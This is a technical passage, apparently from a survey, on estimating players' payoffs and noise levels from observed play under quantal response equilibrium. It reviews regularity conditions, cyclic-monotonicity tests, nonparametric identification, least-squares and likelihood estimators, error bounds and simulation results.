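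Gui and Taşkesen (2025), in *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs*, restrict the errors differently. They fix the distribution of each action's error but not the joint distribution, and assume that players believe whichever joint distribution makes their best option look most valuable. The model gives testable predictions, and in simulations it reproduces the effect of near-duplicate actions, like the two doors, an effect that the logit form misses.

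### Requiring better actions to be more likely

The rigged errors make the thief usually choose the worse warehouse. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, exclude such behaviour by placing four requirements on the choice probabilities themselves:

- every action has a positive probability;
- the probabilities change smoothly with expected payoffs;
- raising one action's expected payoff, with the others unchanged, raises its probability;
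- an action with a higher expected payoff has a higher probability.

These requirements restrict play even in a single game. In one version of matching pennies, the row player wins 9 for Up against Left and 1 for Down against Right, and loses 1 otherwise. The column player wins 1 whenever the row player loses, and loses 1 whenever the row player wins. In any regular QRE, the row player chooses Up at least half the time and the column player chooses Left between a sixth and half of the time, a region that covers one sixth of all possible pairs of choice probabilities. The logit form with a separate temperature for each player can produce any pair inside this region, so play in this game alone can't distinguish it from other regular responses.

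When the payoffs are unknown, regularity turns each equilibrium equation into an inequality. In the two-prize example, the row player chose row 2 more often and the column player chose column 2 more often, so

−0.3θ₁ + 0.7θ₂ > 0,

0.4θ₁ − 0.6θ₂ > 0.

Both prizes must therefore be positive, and the first is between 1.5 and 2.33 times the second. If both players also respond to payoff differences in the same way, the column player, whose probability is 0.7, must face a larger difference than the row player, whose probability is 0.6. This raises the lower limit to 1.86. The logit form narrows the range to a single value, 2.01.

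Regularity is still an assumption, and even errors that haven't been rigged can violate it. In an example from Goeree and colleagues, three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3, and their errors are independent and normal with variances of 10, 0.01 and 0.01. The player almost never picks the second action but picks the first, which is worth less, about 26 per cent of the time (the paper reports about half, but the normal distribution gives 26 per cent). Regularity holds if the errors are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them between actions leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

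Some regular choice rules do not come from adding errors to payoffs. One is the power rule, under which the probability of an action is proportional to its expected payoff raised to the power 1/μ, where μ is the noise level and all payoffs are positive. Log-ratios of choice probabilities then give ratios of payoffs instead of differences. At μ = 0.5, if a player picks the better of two actions 88 per cent of the time, its expected payoff is 2.7 times that of the other. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves play unchanged and adding a constant changes it, which is the reverse of the logit form. Goeree and colleagues cite experiments by Susan Laury and Charles Holt in which the power rule fit better when stakes rose from a few dollars to several hundred.

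### Holding the errors fixed across games

Haile and colleagues thought the most promising tests would compare several games, on the assumption that a player's error distribution stays the same when payoffs change. They call this assumption invariance, and in the logit model it means a constant temperature. Without invariance, an observer can choose a different error distribution to fit each game.

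In *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, Emerson Melo, Kirill Pogorelskiy and Matthew Shum turned this idea into a statistical test. Let u_k(a) be the expected payoff of action a to one player in game k, and p_k(a) the probability that the player chooses it. Let W_k be the average perceived payoff, errors included, of the action that looks best. Now suppose the player moves to game k + 1 but, for each draw of the errors, still takes the action that would have looked best in game k. The average perceived payoff is then

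W_k + Σ_a p_k(a)(u_{k+1}(a) − u_k(a)).

This cannot exceed W_{k+1}, which the player gets by choosing the best-looking action in the new game. Adding up these inequalities around a cycle of games that ends where it began cancels the W terms and leaves

Σ_k Σ_a p_k(a)(u_{k+1}(a) − u_k(a)) ≤ 0.

This is the cyclic monotonicity inequality, and it holds for any error distribution that satisfies invariance. For a cycle of two games it becomes

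Σ_a (p₂(a) − p₁(a))(u₂(a) − u₁(a)) ≥ 0,

so on balance the player must shift towards actions whose expected payoffs have risen relative to the others.

Melo and colleagues had 96 students play four versions of a card-matching game with actions 1, 2 and J. The versions differed only in the row player's payoffs. Each student made 40 choices, some as row and some as column, with a new random opponent each round. The four games form 20 cycles, and each cycle gives one inequality for each role, for a total of 40.

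The pooled data clearly violated the inequalities, with a test statistic of 68.2 against a 5 per cent critical value of 30.0. All the violations came from the row players. For example, the fourth game differs from the first only in that the row player earns 20 instead of 10 when both choose 1. Given the column players' actual choices, the expected payoff of action 1 was 1.65 higher in the fourth game and that of action 2 was 3.24 higher, while that of J barely changed. Yet the row players' use of action 1 rose from 27 to 47 per cent, and their use of action 2 fell from 35 to 22 per cent. The two-game sum is −0.09, but the inequalities require it to be at least zero. The row players seem to have responded to the higher prize but not to the column players' reaction to it.

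The evidence against the model was weaker when Melo and colleagues tested students one at a time. They used each student's own play in the opposite role as a stand-in for beliefs about opponents, and rejected the model for 29 of the 96 students at the 5 per cent level. Differences between people may explain part of the pooled rejection, but 40 choices are also too few to detect many violations. The individual tests check only whether each person responds sensibly to a given belief, not whether the players are in equilibrium.

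The inequalities can also help an observer who, unlike the experimenters, does not know the payoffs. If the payoffs are weighted sums of known features, with weights θ, then each expected payoff is a known vector times θ, so every cycle gives a linear inequality in θ. Data from several games can therefore narrow the range of possible weights without assuming the logit form, although that range may still be wide.

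### Recovering the errors from play

In a Bank of Canada working paper, *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024) go further and recover the error distribution itself. They assume that the experimenter knows how much money each outcome pays but not how much the players value that money.

Consider a player with two actions who chooses the first with probability p, while the opponent chooses their own first action with probability q. Let F be the distribution function of the difference between the player's two errors. In a QRE,

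F⁻¹(p) = A + Bq,

where A and B depend only on the player's own payoffs. An experimenter who changes only the opponent's payoffs moves q without changing A or B. Equal steps in q then produce equal steps in F⁻¹(p), so the observed pairs of p and q trace out the shape of F. With logit errors, F⁻¹(p) is τ times the log odds, so a graph of the log odds against q should be a straight line.

To fix the position and scale of F, the experimenter must know F⁻¹ at two probabilities. Changing the player's own payoffs to a second set of values traces F again. Where the two versions overlap, F is over-identified, meaning that the data determine it more than once, and any disagreement is evidence against QRE. Once F is known, the same equations give the value that players place on money.

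The method requires several conditions:

- the value of money is bounded, continuous and strictly increasing;
- F is continuous and strictly increasing, and does not depend on the payoffs;
- each player's money payoffs vary independently of the opponent's, and together cover an interval;
- choice probabilities respond to both players' payoffs and jump at no more than a finite number of points.

The errors on a player's actions may have different distributions and be correlated in any way. The scale is still ambiguous, so the paper sets one difference in value equal to 1. In some games, including the one in the paper's experiment, one can then infer even the median error instead of assuming that it is zero.

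In the experiment, 100 people in Vienna each played 200 rounds of matching pennies. One payoff for each player changed from round to round, taking 20 values between 10 and 48. Hoelzemann and colleagues rejected QRE for the population as a whole under every set of assumptions, but the misfit was much smaller when they relaxed the logit form. The test statistic was 246 with logit errors and money valued at face value. It fell to 182 when they let the value of money vary, to 95 when they let the error distribution vary instead, and to 94 when they relaxed both. With a free error distribution, the model achieved more than 90 per cent of the possible improvement in fit over random choice.

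The estimated errors were more often small or very large, and less often moderate, than the logit form predicts. People also favoured whichever action was at the top of the screen, as if it paid about €3 more. An observer who used the logit equations without a feature for screen position would wrongly attribute this preference to the payoffs.

A mixture of players can produce such a shape even if each one follows the logit formula. Suppose half the players have a temperature of 0.25 and half have a temperature of 2. On average, they choose the better of two actions 80 per cent of the time when it is worth 1 more, and 87 per cent of the time when it is worth 2 more. The log odds rise from 1.40 to 1.86, so an observer who treats the group as a single logit player will infer that the second payoff gap is 1.33 times the first, although it is actually twice the first.

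For individuals, the assumptions made an even larger difference. Assuming logit errors and utility equal to money payoffs, Hoelzemann and colleagues rejected the hypothesis of noisy responses to the opponent's actual play for 70 per cent of participants. Relaxing either assumption reduced this to about 50 per cent, and relaxing both reduced it to 30 per cent. A more flexible model is always harder to reject, but in simulations with 200 choices per player, the flexible test still rejected the hypothesis for more than 90 per cent of players who held mistaken beliefs about their opponents. Wrongly assuming logit errors can lead to rejecting QRE when it holds. In simulations of QRE play with 2,000 rounds and lopsided errors, a 5 per cent test based on the logit form rejected QRE every time, while the flexible test rejected it 7.7 per cent of the time.

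### Checking the fit within one game

An observer with a single game and the logit form can still check the assumptions in one way. If m + n − 2 exceeds d, the system Xβ = y has more equations than unknowns, and for most conceivable play no β satisfies it. Virk and colleagues estimate β by least squares, which minimizes the length of the residual, y − Xβ. If the strategies are known exactly, a nonzero residual means that at least one assumption is wrong. In a finite sample, chance alone also leaves some residual.

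The rock-paper-scissors game with prizes of 1, 2 and 3 gives four equations in three unknown prizes. In the earlier example, the row player had a temperature of 1 and the column player a temperature of 4. If an observer wrongly assumes that they share one temperature, the length of the residual is 39 per cent of the length of y. The least-squares prizes are all negative, at −1.30, −0.28 and −0.54, so the players appear to prefer losing to winning.

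We can't tell from the residual alone which assumption is wrong. Letting the players' temperatures differ adds a fourth unknown, removes the residual and recovers the true prizes up to scale. But keeping one temperature and adding a feature for the row player's choice of rock also removes the residual, with an estimated bonus of about 1.0τ for playing rock. Mistaken beliefs, or errors that don't follow the logit form, could produce the same play.

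A small residual does not prove that the model is right either. If the observer omits a feature whose column in X is a weighted sum of the others, the other weights absorb its effect and the residual stays at zero. The check also has little power to distinguish similar error distributions. Suppose the observer of the two-prize game knows that the first prize is twice the second, so that two equations determine one unknown. The two equations give a second prize of 4.05τ and 4.24τ under logit, and 2.53σ and 2.62σ under probit. The two estimates nearly agree under either form, so the data give little reason to prefer one.

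Further observations can narrow down the cause. Asking players what they expect their opponents to do tests whether their beliefs are correct. Changing only the opponent's payoffs tests the logit form, which predicts that a player's log odds of choosing one action over another should be linear in the player's stated expectations.

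## Estimating from a finite number of plays

In practice an observer has a record of moves, not the exact strategies μ and ν. The simplest remedy is to use the frequency of each action in place of its probability. Virk and colleagues call their version of this normalised least squares. It takes N independent plays and the length C of θ, and has four steps:

1. Count how often each player chose each action and divide by N, which gives the estimated strategies μ̂ and ν̂.
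2. Put these frequencies into the formulas for X and y, which gives X̂ and ŷ.
3. Find the β̂ that makes X̂β − ŷ as short as possible. If X̂ has rank d, this is β̂ = (X̂ᵀX̂)⁻¹X̂ᵀŷ, an estimate of θ/τ.
4. Rescale: τ̂ = C/‖β̂‖ and θ̂ = τ̂β̂.

Liao and colleagues also use least squares, but they know τ, so they multiply β̂ by it and need no assumption about length.

Suppose the row player chooses row 1 in 240 of 600 plays of the two-prize game, and the column player chooses column 1 in 180 of them. The frequencies are 0.4 and 0.3, so β̂ = (8.36, 4.16). If the observer knows θ has length 1, τ̂ is 0.107. Another 600 plays by the same players would produce slightly different counts, and the estimates can change much more than the counts.

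### How far the estimates move

The frequency of an action with probability p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). With 600 plays this is about 0.02 for both row 1 and column 1. The table shows what happens when one of the frequencies changes by that much:

| Frequency of row 1 | Frequency of column 1 | θ₁/θ₂ | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 2.01 | 0.107 |
| 0.42 | 0.30 | 2.00 | 0.138 |
| 0.38 | 0.30 | 2.04 | 0.080 |
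| 0.40 | 0.32 | 1.87 | 0.093 |

A change of two percentage points in the row player's frequency moves the estimated temperature by more than a quarter but hardly affects the ratio of the prizes. Solving the two equations in general shows why. With y₁ = log(μ(2)/μ(1)) and y₂ = log(ν(2)/ν(1)),

β₁ = (μ(2)y₁ + ν(2)y₂) / (μ(1) − ν(1)),

β₂ = (μ(1)y₁ + ν(1)y₂) / (μ(1) − ν(1)).

Both weights have the same denominator, which is only 0.1 here. Raising μ(1) to 0.42 increases the denominator by a fifth and shrinks both weights. The denominator cancels from their ratio, so the near failure of the rank condition in this game mostly affects the scale of β, which determines τ.

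With both players' sampling errors included, the standard error at 600 plays is about 0.031 for τ (29 per cent of its value) and 0.14 for the ratio (7 per cent). The observer would need about 5,000 plays to reduce the standard error of τ to 10 per cent of τ.

The outside fact that fixes the scale also determines whether the error falls mainly on the prizes or on the temperature. If the row player's frequency happens to be 0.42, an observer who knows the length of θ still infers prizes of 0.895 and 0.447, which are almost exactly right, but gets the temperature wrong. An observer who instead knows that the temperature is 0.107 infers prizes of 0.696 and 0.348, which are 22 per cent too low.

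With only 100 plays, column 1 has about a 6 per cent chance of coming up more often than row 1. If it does, the denominator changes sign and both estimated prizes are negative. The estimated temperature does not reveal this error, because C/‖β̂‖ is always positive.

### Following the error through the calculation

Virk and colleagues prove a bound on the error for games of any size. They take the length of θ to be 1 and follow the sampling error through the four steps.

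**Frequencies.** With probability at least 1 − δ, the absolute errors in the row player's frequencies add up to no more than

ε_μ = √(2 log(2^(m+1)/δ)/N),

and the column player's to no more than ε_ν, which has n in place of m. Let ε be the sum of the two bounds. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

**The linear system.** The entries of X are averages of features, so errors in the frequencies carry over in proportion. If no feature vector is longer than L, then

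‖X̂ − X‖ ≤ C_X ε, where C_X = 2L√(m + n).

(The length of a matrix here means the most that it can stretch a vector of length 1.) The vector y contains logarithms, and the slope of log x is 1/x, so the same error matters more for a rare action. If every action has probability at least ξ, and ε_μ and ε_ν are both below ξ/2, then

‖ŷ − y‖ ≤ C_Y ε, where C_Y = √(8(m + n))/ξ.

**Least squares.** Since y = Xβ, the error in β̂ is exactly

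β̂ − β = X̂⁺[(ŷ − y) − (X̂ − X)β],

where X̂⁺ is the matrix (X̂ᵀX̂)⁻¹X̂ᵀ from step 3. How much X̂⁺ can magnify an error depends on the smallest singular value of X, written σ, which is the shortest that Xv can be when v has length 1. It is zero when the rank condition fails and 0.096 in the two-prize game. With enough data, the smallest singular value of X̂ is at least σ/2, so X̂⁺ lengthens a vector by a factor of at most 2/σ. The length of β is 1/τ, which gives

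‖β̂ − β‖ ≤ C_LS ε, where C_LS = (2/σ)(C_X/τ + C_Y).

**Rescaling.** The temperature is 1/‖β‖. The slope of 1/x at x = 1/τ is −τ², so an error in the length of β changes τ by about τ² times as much. Allowing a factor of two for larger errors, the bounds are

|τ̂ − τ| ≤ 2τ²C_LS ε,

‖θ̂ − θ‖ ≤ 4τC_LS ε.

Both errors therefore shrink as N^(−1/2), so halving them takes four times as many plays. The analysis assumes independent plays. If players alternate between actions or change their strategies as they learn, the formula no longer applies as it stands.

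The bounds show what the error depends on, but they are far too loose for choosing a sample size. With δ = 0.05, the theorem applies to the two-prize game only once N reaches about 2.6 million. At that point it guarantees only that the error in τ is at most τ, whereas the actual standard error is about 0.4 per cent of τ.

When τ is known, Liao and colleagues bound the error in the whole payoff table. If the rank condition holds, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

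‖Q̂ − Q‖² is at most a constant times (m² + n² + (m + n) log(1/δ))/N,

where the left side is the sum of the squared errors in all mn payoffs. The error itself again shrinks at the rate N^(−1/2). Doubling the number of actions on each side roughly quadruples the bound, but it also quadruples the number of payoffs, so the bound on the average squared error per payoff stays about the same. This makes large games look easier than they are. The constant depends on the probability of the rarest action, and in a game with 100 actions per player, some action must have a probability of 0.01 or less.

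### Players who are too noisy or too precise

Dividing the bound for τ by τ gives the relative error,

|τ̂ − τ|/τ ≤ (4/σ)(C_X + τC_Y)ε.

If the players are very noisy, the term τC_Y is large. Their play is close to uniform, and the true log-ratios shrink in proportion to 1/τ, but the sampling noise in the estimated log-ratios doesn't shrink. When τ is large enough, the observer can't distinguish the effect of the players' preferences from chance.

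Very precise players make estimation harder in one of two ways. If one action is clearly worse than another, its probability falls exponentially as τ falls, so ξ becomes very small and C_Y very large. If the players approach a Nash equilibrium in which they mix between all their actions, no action becomes rare, but σ must shrink with τ, because Xθ = τy and θ has length 1, so σ is at most τ‖y‖. Small shifts in the opponent's frequencies can then change which action looks better, as in Ochs's experiment.

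The two-prize game shows both extremes. Let the prizes be 2 and 1, and suppose the observer knows the length of θ. The last column gives the approximate number of plays needed for the standard error of τ̂ to be 10 per cent of τ:

| Temperature τ | Row 1 | Column 1 | Plays needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.346 | 0.323 | 85,000 |
| 0.25 | 0.404 | 0.301 | 4,800 |
| 0.5 | 0.466 | 0.311 | 2,800 |
| 1 | 0.522 | 0.362 | 4,900 |
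| 5 | 0.521 | 0.472 | 780,000 |

The two probabilities are both one third at the Nash equilibrium of this game and both one half under uniform play. Estimating τ requires dividing by their difference, which is zero in both cases. An experimenter who can set the stakes should therefore avoid stakes so high that the players reach Nash equilibrium or so low that they choose at random.

### Actions that nobody takes

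If a player never chooses some action, that action's observed frequency is zero and its log-ratio is minus infinity, so least squares has no solution. The chance of not seeing an action with probability ξ in N plays is about exp(−Nξ), so it takes about 3/ξ plays to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. For the follower at τ = 0.1 in the earlier leader-follower example, that is about 66,000 plays. The bounds above rule out this problem by assuming that ε_μ and ε_ν are below ξ/2, and the published algorithm of Virk and colleagues has no step to handle it.

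A common fix for zero counts is to add a small number to every count. Suppose a player chose action 1 in 300 of 600 plays and never chose action 2. Adding one half to each count implies that action 2 is worth 6.4τ less than action 1, while adding 1 implies a gap of 5.7τ. The added number determines the estimate because the data give no upper limit on the gap. The data do give a lower limit of about log(0.5/0.005) = 4.6 times τ, because action 2 would probably have appeared if its probability were above 0.005.

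The observer can also leave out the equation for the missing action. The remaining comparisons are still correct under the logit formula, but X may lose rank, and the observer ignores the fact that the action is unattractive. It is better to keep that fact as an inequality, here a gap of at least 4.6τ.

A third option is to assume a formula for the strategies themselves, as Liao and colleagues do for Markov games. In their formula, the log-probability of each action in a state is a weighted sum of known features, plus a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. They estimate the weights by maximum likelihood. Every estimated probability is then positive, even in a state the players never visited. They suggest that similar methods could help in matrix games with many actions. But these features are a separate assumption from the payoff features φ. In equilibrium, a player's log-probabilities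 depend on the payoff features averaged over the opponent's strategy, and a formula chosen in advance may not be able to match them.

The economists' plug-in method uses the frequencies only to compute X̂, then fits a logit regression to each player's choices. Because it takes no logarithms of frequencies, it can handle an action with a count of zero, provided the features tie that action's payoff to those of actions the player did choose. If they don't, the best-fitting payoff for the unchosen action is minus infinity.

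### Confidence sets

A single estimate is misleading when many weights fit equally well. Both papers therefore construct a confidence set, which has a high probability of containing the whole identified set. The confidence set includes every candidate that comes close enough to solving the estimated equations.

With τ unknown, the set that Virk and colleagues propose contains all pairs (θ, τ) with ‖θ‖ = C, τ > 0 and

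‖X̂θ − τŷ‖² ≤ κ.

To choose the threshold κ, they ask how badly a correct pair could fail these equations because of sampling error. A correct pair satisfies Xθ = τy, so

X̂θ − τŷ = (X̂ − X)θ − τ(ŷ − y),

and the length of this is at most (C_X C + C_Y τ)ε. Since τ is unknown, they assume that it is no larger than some known τ_max and set κ = (C_X C + C_Y τ_max)²ε².

The observer does not need to know τ_max. The bound holds for each correct pair at its own temperature, so the observer can use the threshold (C_X C + C_Y τ)²ε², where τ is the candidate's temperature, and keep the same guarantee. If the observer does not know the smallest probability ξ that enters C_Y, they can use the smallest observed frequency minus its possible error as a lower limit for ξ, as long as this is positive.

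Liao and colleagues know τ, so their set contains only weights. They keep every θ whose squared length is at most M and whose squared residual, with τ included in the log-ratios, is at most

κ = 2(M‖Φ₁‖² + nτ²/(min ν − ε₂)²)ε₂² + 2(M‖Φ₂‖² + mτ²/(min μ − ε₁)²)ε₁².

Here Φ₁ and Φ₂ list the differences in features between each player's actions, ε₁ and ε₂ bound the errors in the two estimated strategies, and min μ and min ν are the probabilities of the rarest actions. The formula requires M, τ and the true smallest probabilities. As N grows, κ shrinks in proportion to 1/N, and the confidence set converges to the identified set at the rate N^(−1/2), measured by the largest distance from a point in either set to the nearest point in the other.

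These thresholds are so conservative that the sets can be useless at realistic sample sizes. Take the two-prize game with 600 plays, and suppose the observer knows that τ is at most 0.2 and ξ is 0.3. For 95 per cent confidence, the square root of Virk and colleagues' threshold is about 2.0. Every θ of length 1 leaves a smaller residual than that at every temperature below 1, so the set includes all the possible prizes, even negative ones. It still includes temperatures arbitrarily close to zero until the observer has about 270,000 plays.

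The usual large-sample method of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an approximate 95 per cent interval for τ of 0.05 to 0.17 from the same 600 plays. Such intervals are unreliable when X is close to losing rank. A better general approach is to estimate how much each entry of X̂θ − τŷ varies from sample to sample and keep the pairs (θ, τ) whose residuals are no larger than chance would usually produce. This doesn't require the rank condition, but its coverage is approximate, whereas the two papers' guarantees hold at any sample size large enough to meet their conditions.

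### Solving the game at every step

Unlike least squares, maximum likelihood involves solving for the QRE at every set of weights tried. It then calculates how probable the recorded moves would be under that QRE and adjusts the weights to make them more probable.

In 2018, Ling and colleagues built a solver that makes this practical for zero-sum games. It finds the equilibrium by Newton's method, which repeatedly solves a linear approximation to the equilibrium conditions. Each step solves a linear system in m + n + 2 unknowns, which are the probabilities in the two strategies and one extra variable per player to make those probabilities add up to one. The solver then needs only one more linear system of the same size to find how the likelihood changes with each payoff in the table. A gradient method uses this to adjust the payoffs, or the parameters of a neural network that predicts them.

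Training is slow because it requires solving for equilibria many times. In one test, the prizes in rock-paper-scissors depended on two measured quantities that differed between observations, so each observation was a new game. Training on 2,000 observations for 2,000 passes meant solving about four million small games. In large games, solving the linear systems also becomes slow. In 2019, Ling and colleagues replaced Newton's method with one that alternates between the two players' smoothed best responses and solves no linear systems. They reported speedups of orders of magnitude on randomly generated games and one-card poker.

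The likelihood method can use data that least squares can't. Least squares needs the frequency of each move, which the observer can't estimate when the game changes with every observation. It also needs both players' moves to compute X. The likelihood method needs only one player's moves, because the equilibrium calculation supplies the other player's strategy. In a simulated security game, Ling and colleagues recovered the values of the attacker's targets from the defender's moves alone.

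Maximum likelihood still needs enough data. With about 200 observations of rock-paper-scissors, the estimated weights could diverge from the true ones. Increasing the number of observations from 2,000 to 5,000 made the predicted strategies much more accurate but didn't improve the weights, as expected when very different weights lead to nearly the same play.

Bland and Turocy take the payoffs as known and use maximum likelihood to estimate only the precision λ. As λ increases from zero, the equilibrium traces a curve that starts at uniform play. Their method takes a short step along the tangent to this curve, uses Newton's method to return to the curve, and repeats, taking longer steps where the curve is nearly straight. The direction of the curve also shows whether the likelihood is rising or falling, so finding the likelihood's peaks takes almost no extra computation. The likelihood can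 have more than one peak, even in a two-by-two game, so the search should continue past the first.

Calculating expected payoffs takes most of the computing time, which is a serious obstacle with many players but not with two. For an auction with two bidders, 50 possible values for each and 100 possible bids, the computation took about 20 minutes on an ordinary computer. Bland and Turocy conclude that computing time is rarely, if ever, a good reason to use the plug-in method in a two-player game. But if the payoffs are also unknown, every change in them changes the curve.

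### What the shortcut loses

In the two-prize game, maximum likelihood would give the same estimates as least squares. There are two equations and two unknown weights, so β̂ solves the estimated equations exactly, and the observed frequencies are the QRE of the estimated game. No other strategies could make the recorded moves more probable. The two methods also agree in any zero-sum game where X̂ is square and invertible. The sensitivity of τ in this example therefore comes from the data, and switching to maximum likelihood would not remove it.

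The methods differ when there are more equations than weights. Least squares then gives every equation the same importance, although a log-ratio that involves a rare action is much noisier than the others. For example, suppose a player has three actions worth 0, −θ and −5θ, whatever the opponent does, and θ = τ. The player chooses them 73, 27 and 0.5 per cent of the time. After 10,000 plays, the least-squares estimate β̂, whose true value is 1, has a standard error of about 0.028. Discarding the equation for the rare action would reduce it to 0.023. Maximum likelihood gives 0.018, as does least squares if the observer weights the equations according to how noisy they are and how their errors are correlated.

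Noise in the opponent's frequencies is a second source of error. Bland and Turocy measured its effect on the plug-in method, which uses the same estimated expected payoffs as least squares. They simulated an auction in which two bidders each had one of six private values and bid between 0 and 6. Each of the 200 simulated samples at each precision contained 40 bids for every value. These are the median estimates of λ for the version of the auction with lower values:

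| True λ | Plug-in | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.94 | 1.99 |
| 4 | 3.83 | 3.97 |
| 8 | 7.39 | 8.10 |
| 16 | 12.90 | 16.10 |

The plug-in method overestimates how noisy the bidders are, especially when they are precise. At λ = 16, its median estimate corresponds to a temperature 24 per cent too high. This is probably because errors in the estimated payoffs weaken the measured relationship between payoffs and the bidders' choices, just as measurement error in an explanatory variable flattens the slope in an ordinary regression.

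The size of the bias also depends on the game. In a version of the auction with slightly higher values, the median plug-in estimate at λ = 16 was 15.02. Someone comparing the two auctions could therefore wrongly conclude that bidders were more careful in the second, even though their precision was the same in both. Payoff estimates can also be biased. When Bland and Turocy added an unknown bonus of 1 for the pleasure of winning, the median plug-in estimate of the bonus at λ = 16 was 0.96 in the low-value auction and 1.00 in the high-value auction, while maximum likelihood gave 1.00 in both.

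With a large sample, an observer can combine the two approaches by starting the maximum likelihood search from the least-squares estimate. A single Newton step on the likelihood then gives an estimate as precise as the full search would.

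## Tests on simulated players

Simulations let an experimenter choose the payoffs and the temperature, then compare the estimates with the true values. Liao and colleagues and Virk and colleagues each choose features, weights and a temperature, solve numerically for the equilibrium, draw moves at random from it, and run their estimator on the moves.

### Games with enough information

In the first test by Liao and colleagues, the row player has four actions and the column player six, which gives eight equations for only two unknown weights, whose true values are 0.8 and −0.6. The estimator is given the temperature, which is 2 (η = 0.5 in their notation). They drew N pairs of moves, with N between 1,000 and 1,000,000, and repeated the test 100 times at each sample size. As N grew, the errors in the weights and in the payoff table both shrank at close to the predicted rate of N^(−1/2), and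 the equilibrium of the estimated game approached the true one.

Virk and colleagues tested a harder problem, in which the length of θ is known but the temperature τ is not. Each player has ten actions, and there are five features. They drew the features and weights from a standard normal distribution, scaled the weights to length 1, and set the temperature to 2. The predicted rate has a slope of −0.5 on a log-log plot of error against N. Averaged over 50 trials, the slopes were −0.49 for θ and −0.48 for τ.

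These results are good evidence that the algebra is right and that the rate holds at practical sample sizes. The published error bound could not have shown that the rate holds at these sizes, because for games like these it applies only after something like hundreds of millions of plays. At 10,000 plays, the average error in θ had fallen to 0.124, which is still 12 per cent of the length of θ, even though each action had appeared about 1,000 times. At the same rate, reducing the error to 0.01 would take about 1.5 million plays.

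The simulated players are also unusually easy to study. Individual payoffs in these games have a standard deviation of 1, but an action's expected payoff typically differs from the mean by only about 0.3 because it averages over the opponent's ten actions. At a temperature of 2, most actions therefore have probabilities between about 8 and 12 per cent, and none is rare enough to cause problems when taking logarithms. Errors in the opponent's frequencies contribute only about 2 per cent of the variance of the noise in each equation. The test therefore avoids both the missing actions and the bias that Bland and Turocy found with precise bidders.

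People are probably less noisy than these simulated players, whose temperature is 2. The hundred payoffs in such a game typically span a range of about 5, so that temperature is 0.4 of the range. In the experiments that Wu and colleagues cite, the estimated temperature is between about 0.06 and 0.25 of the range. Liao and colleagues also use a temperature of 2 in all their tests, so neither paper shows how the estimates behave when players are less noisy.

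### Right play, wrong payoffs

The second test by Liao and colleagues has six actions per player and six features. Liao and colleagues describe the weights as only partially identifiable, which means that X has a rank below six even though there are ten equations for the six weights. The paper doesn't list the features, so a reader can't tell why the rank is low. Features drawn at random, as in the games of Virk and colleagues, would almost certainly have given rank six.

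The algorithm picks one θ from the confidence set, which here contains every θ with a squared length of at most 4 and a squared residual of at most 1,000/N. As N grew, the predicted equilibrium approached the true one, but the estimated weights and payoffs did not necessarily approach their true values.

The way the set is built guarantees that whichever θ the algorithm picks has an equilibrium close to the observed play. With a million plays, the residual of any θ in the set is at most 0.032. Dividing by the temperature shows that the log-ratios θ implies against the observed opponent differ from the observed ones by at most 0.016. Only the cap on length limits how far θ can move in a direction that doesn't affect the residual.

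A near failure of the rank condition could look much like an exact one. If the smallest singular value of X were 0.01 instead of zero, θ could still move by about 3 in the corresponding direction at a million plays without violating the limit on the residual. The weights would eventually converge, but not within the range of sample sizes tested.

Predicted play also converged faster than payoffs in a Markov game. It had four states, six steps, five actions per player and two features, and the reward weights were again 0.8 and −0.6 at every step. These are the average errors that Liao and colleagues report over 100 repetitions:

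| Sample size | Reward error | Equilibrium error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.46 | 0.0071 |
| 20,000 | 1.90 | 0.0051 |
| 50,000 | 1.56 | 0.0033 |
| 100,000 | 1.44 | 0.0024 |

The reward error is the square root of the summed squared errors in the reward table. The equilibrium error is the sum of the two players' total variation distances, each of which is half the sum of the absolute errors in the predicted probabilities. The two columns have different units, so only their rates of decline are comparable. At the N^(−1/2) rate, ten times as much data should divide an error by about 3.2. The equilibrium error fell by a factor of 2.9, but the reward error by a factor of only 1.7.

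The reward error also seems to be levelling off. The last doubling of the sample reduced it by 8 per cent, compared with the 29 per cent that the theoretical rate implies. If the squared error is modelled as a constant plus a term inversely proportional to the sample size, the fitted curve matches all four values to within about 2 per cent and flattens out at an error of about 1.2. Four points can't establish a limit, but there is reason to expect one because, under the paper's assumptions about transitions, play determines the rewards at each step only up to an added constant, and more data can't correct an error in that constant. Liao and colleagues conclude that their reward estimates are statistically consistent, meaning that they approach the truth as the sample grows. The table supports convergence for predicted play but not for rewards.

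Predicting play is easier than recovering the weights because some errors in the weights cancel out when players compare payoffs, so they don't affect predictions in the same game. Both papers test predictions only in the game that supplied the data, not in a new game where the errors might no longer cancel. In the warehouse game, thieves with different weights played identically until the penalty and the options changed.

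### The cost of a wrong temperature

To show why the temperature matters, Virk and colleagues compared their estimator with the standard one, which takes the temperature as given. The games were of the same kind as before, with a true temperature of 2 and 10,000 plays:

| Information given to the estimator | Average error in θ |
|---|---|
| Correct length of θ, no temperature | 0.124 |
| Correct temperature, τ = 2 | 0.140 |
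| Wrong temperature, τ = 1 | 0.503 |
| Wrong temperature, τ = 4 | 1.045 |

All four estimates start from the same least-squares estimate of β = θ/τ. The standard method multiplies β̂ by the temperature it has been given. With unlimited data, an observer who assumed τ = 4 would compute 4 × θ/2 = 2θ, which is wrong by the whole length of θ. In general, when θ has length 1, the error from a wrong temperature is

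|assumed τ/true τ − 1|.

This scale error equals 0.5 for an assumed temperature of 1 and 1 for an assumed temperature of 4, so it accounts for almost all of the last two errors in the table. The rest is sampling error, which scales with the assumed temperature and is, on average, orthogonal to the scale error. The expected totals are therefore √(0.5² + 0.07²) ≈ 0.505 and √(1² + 0.28²) ≈ 1.04.

A wrong temperature therefore halves or doubles every weight but leaves their ratios as accurate as before. Virk and colleagues present the comparison as evidence that their joint method is necessary, but they gave that method the correct length and gave two of its three rivals a wrong temperature. If they had given it half the true length, its error would also have been about 0.5. An observer should use whichever outside fact is more reliable, the length or the temperature, and the comparison doesn't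 help with that choice.

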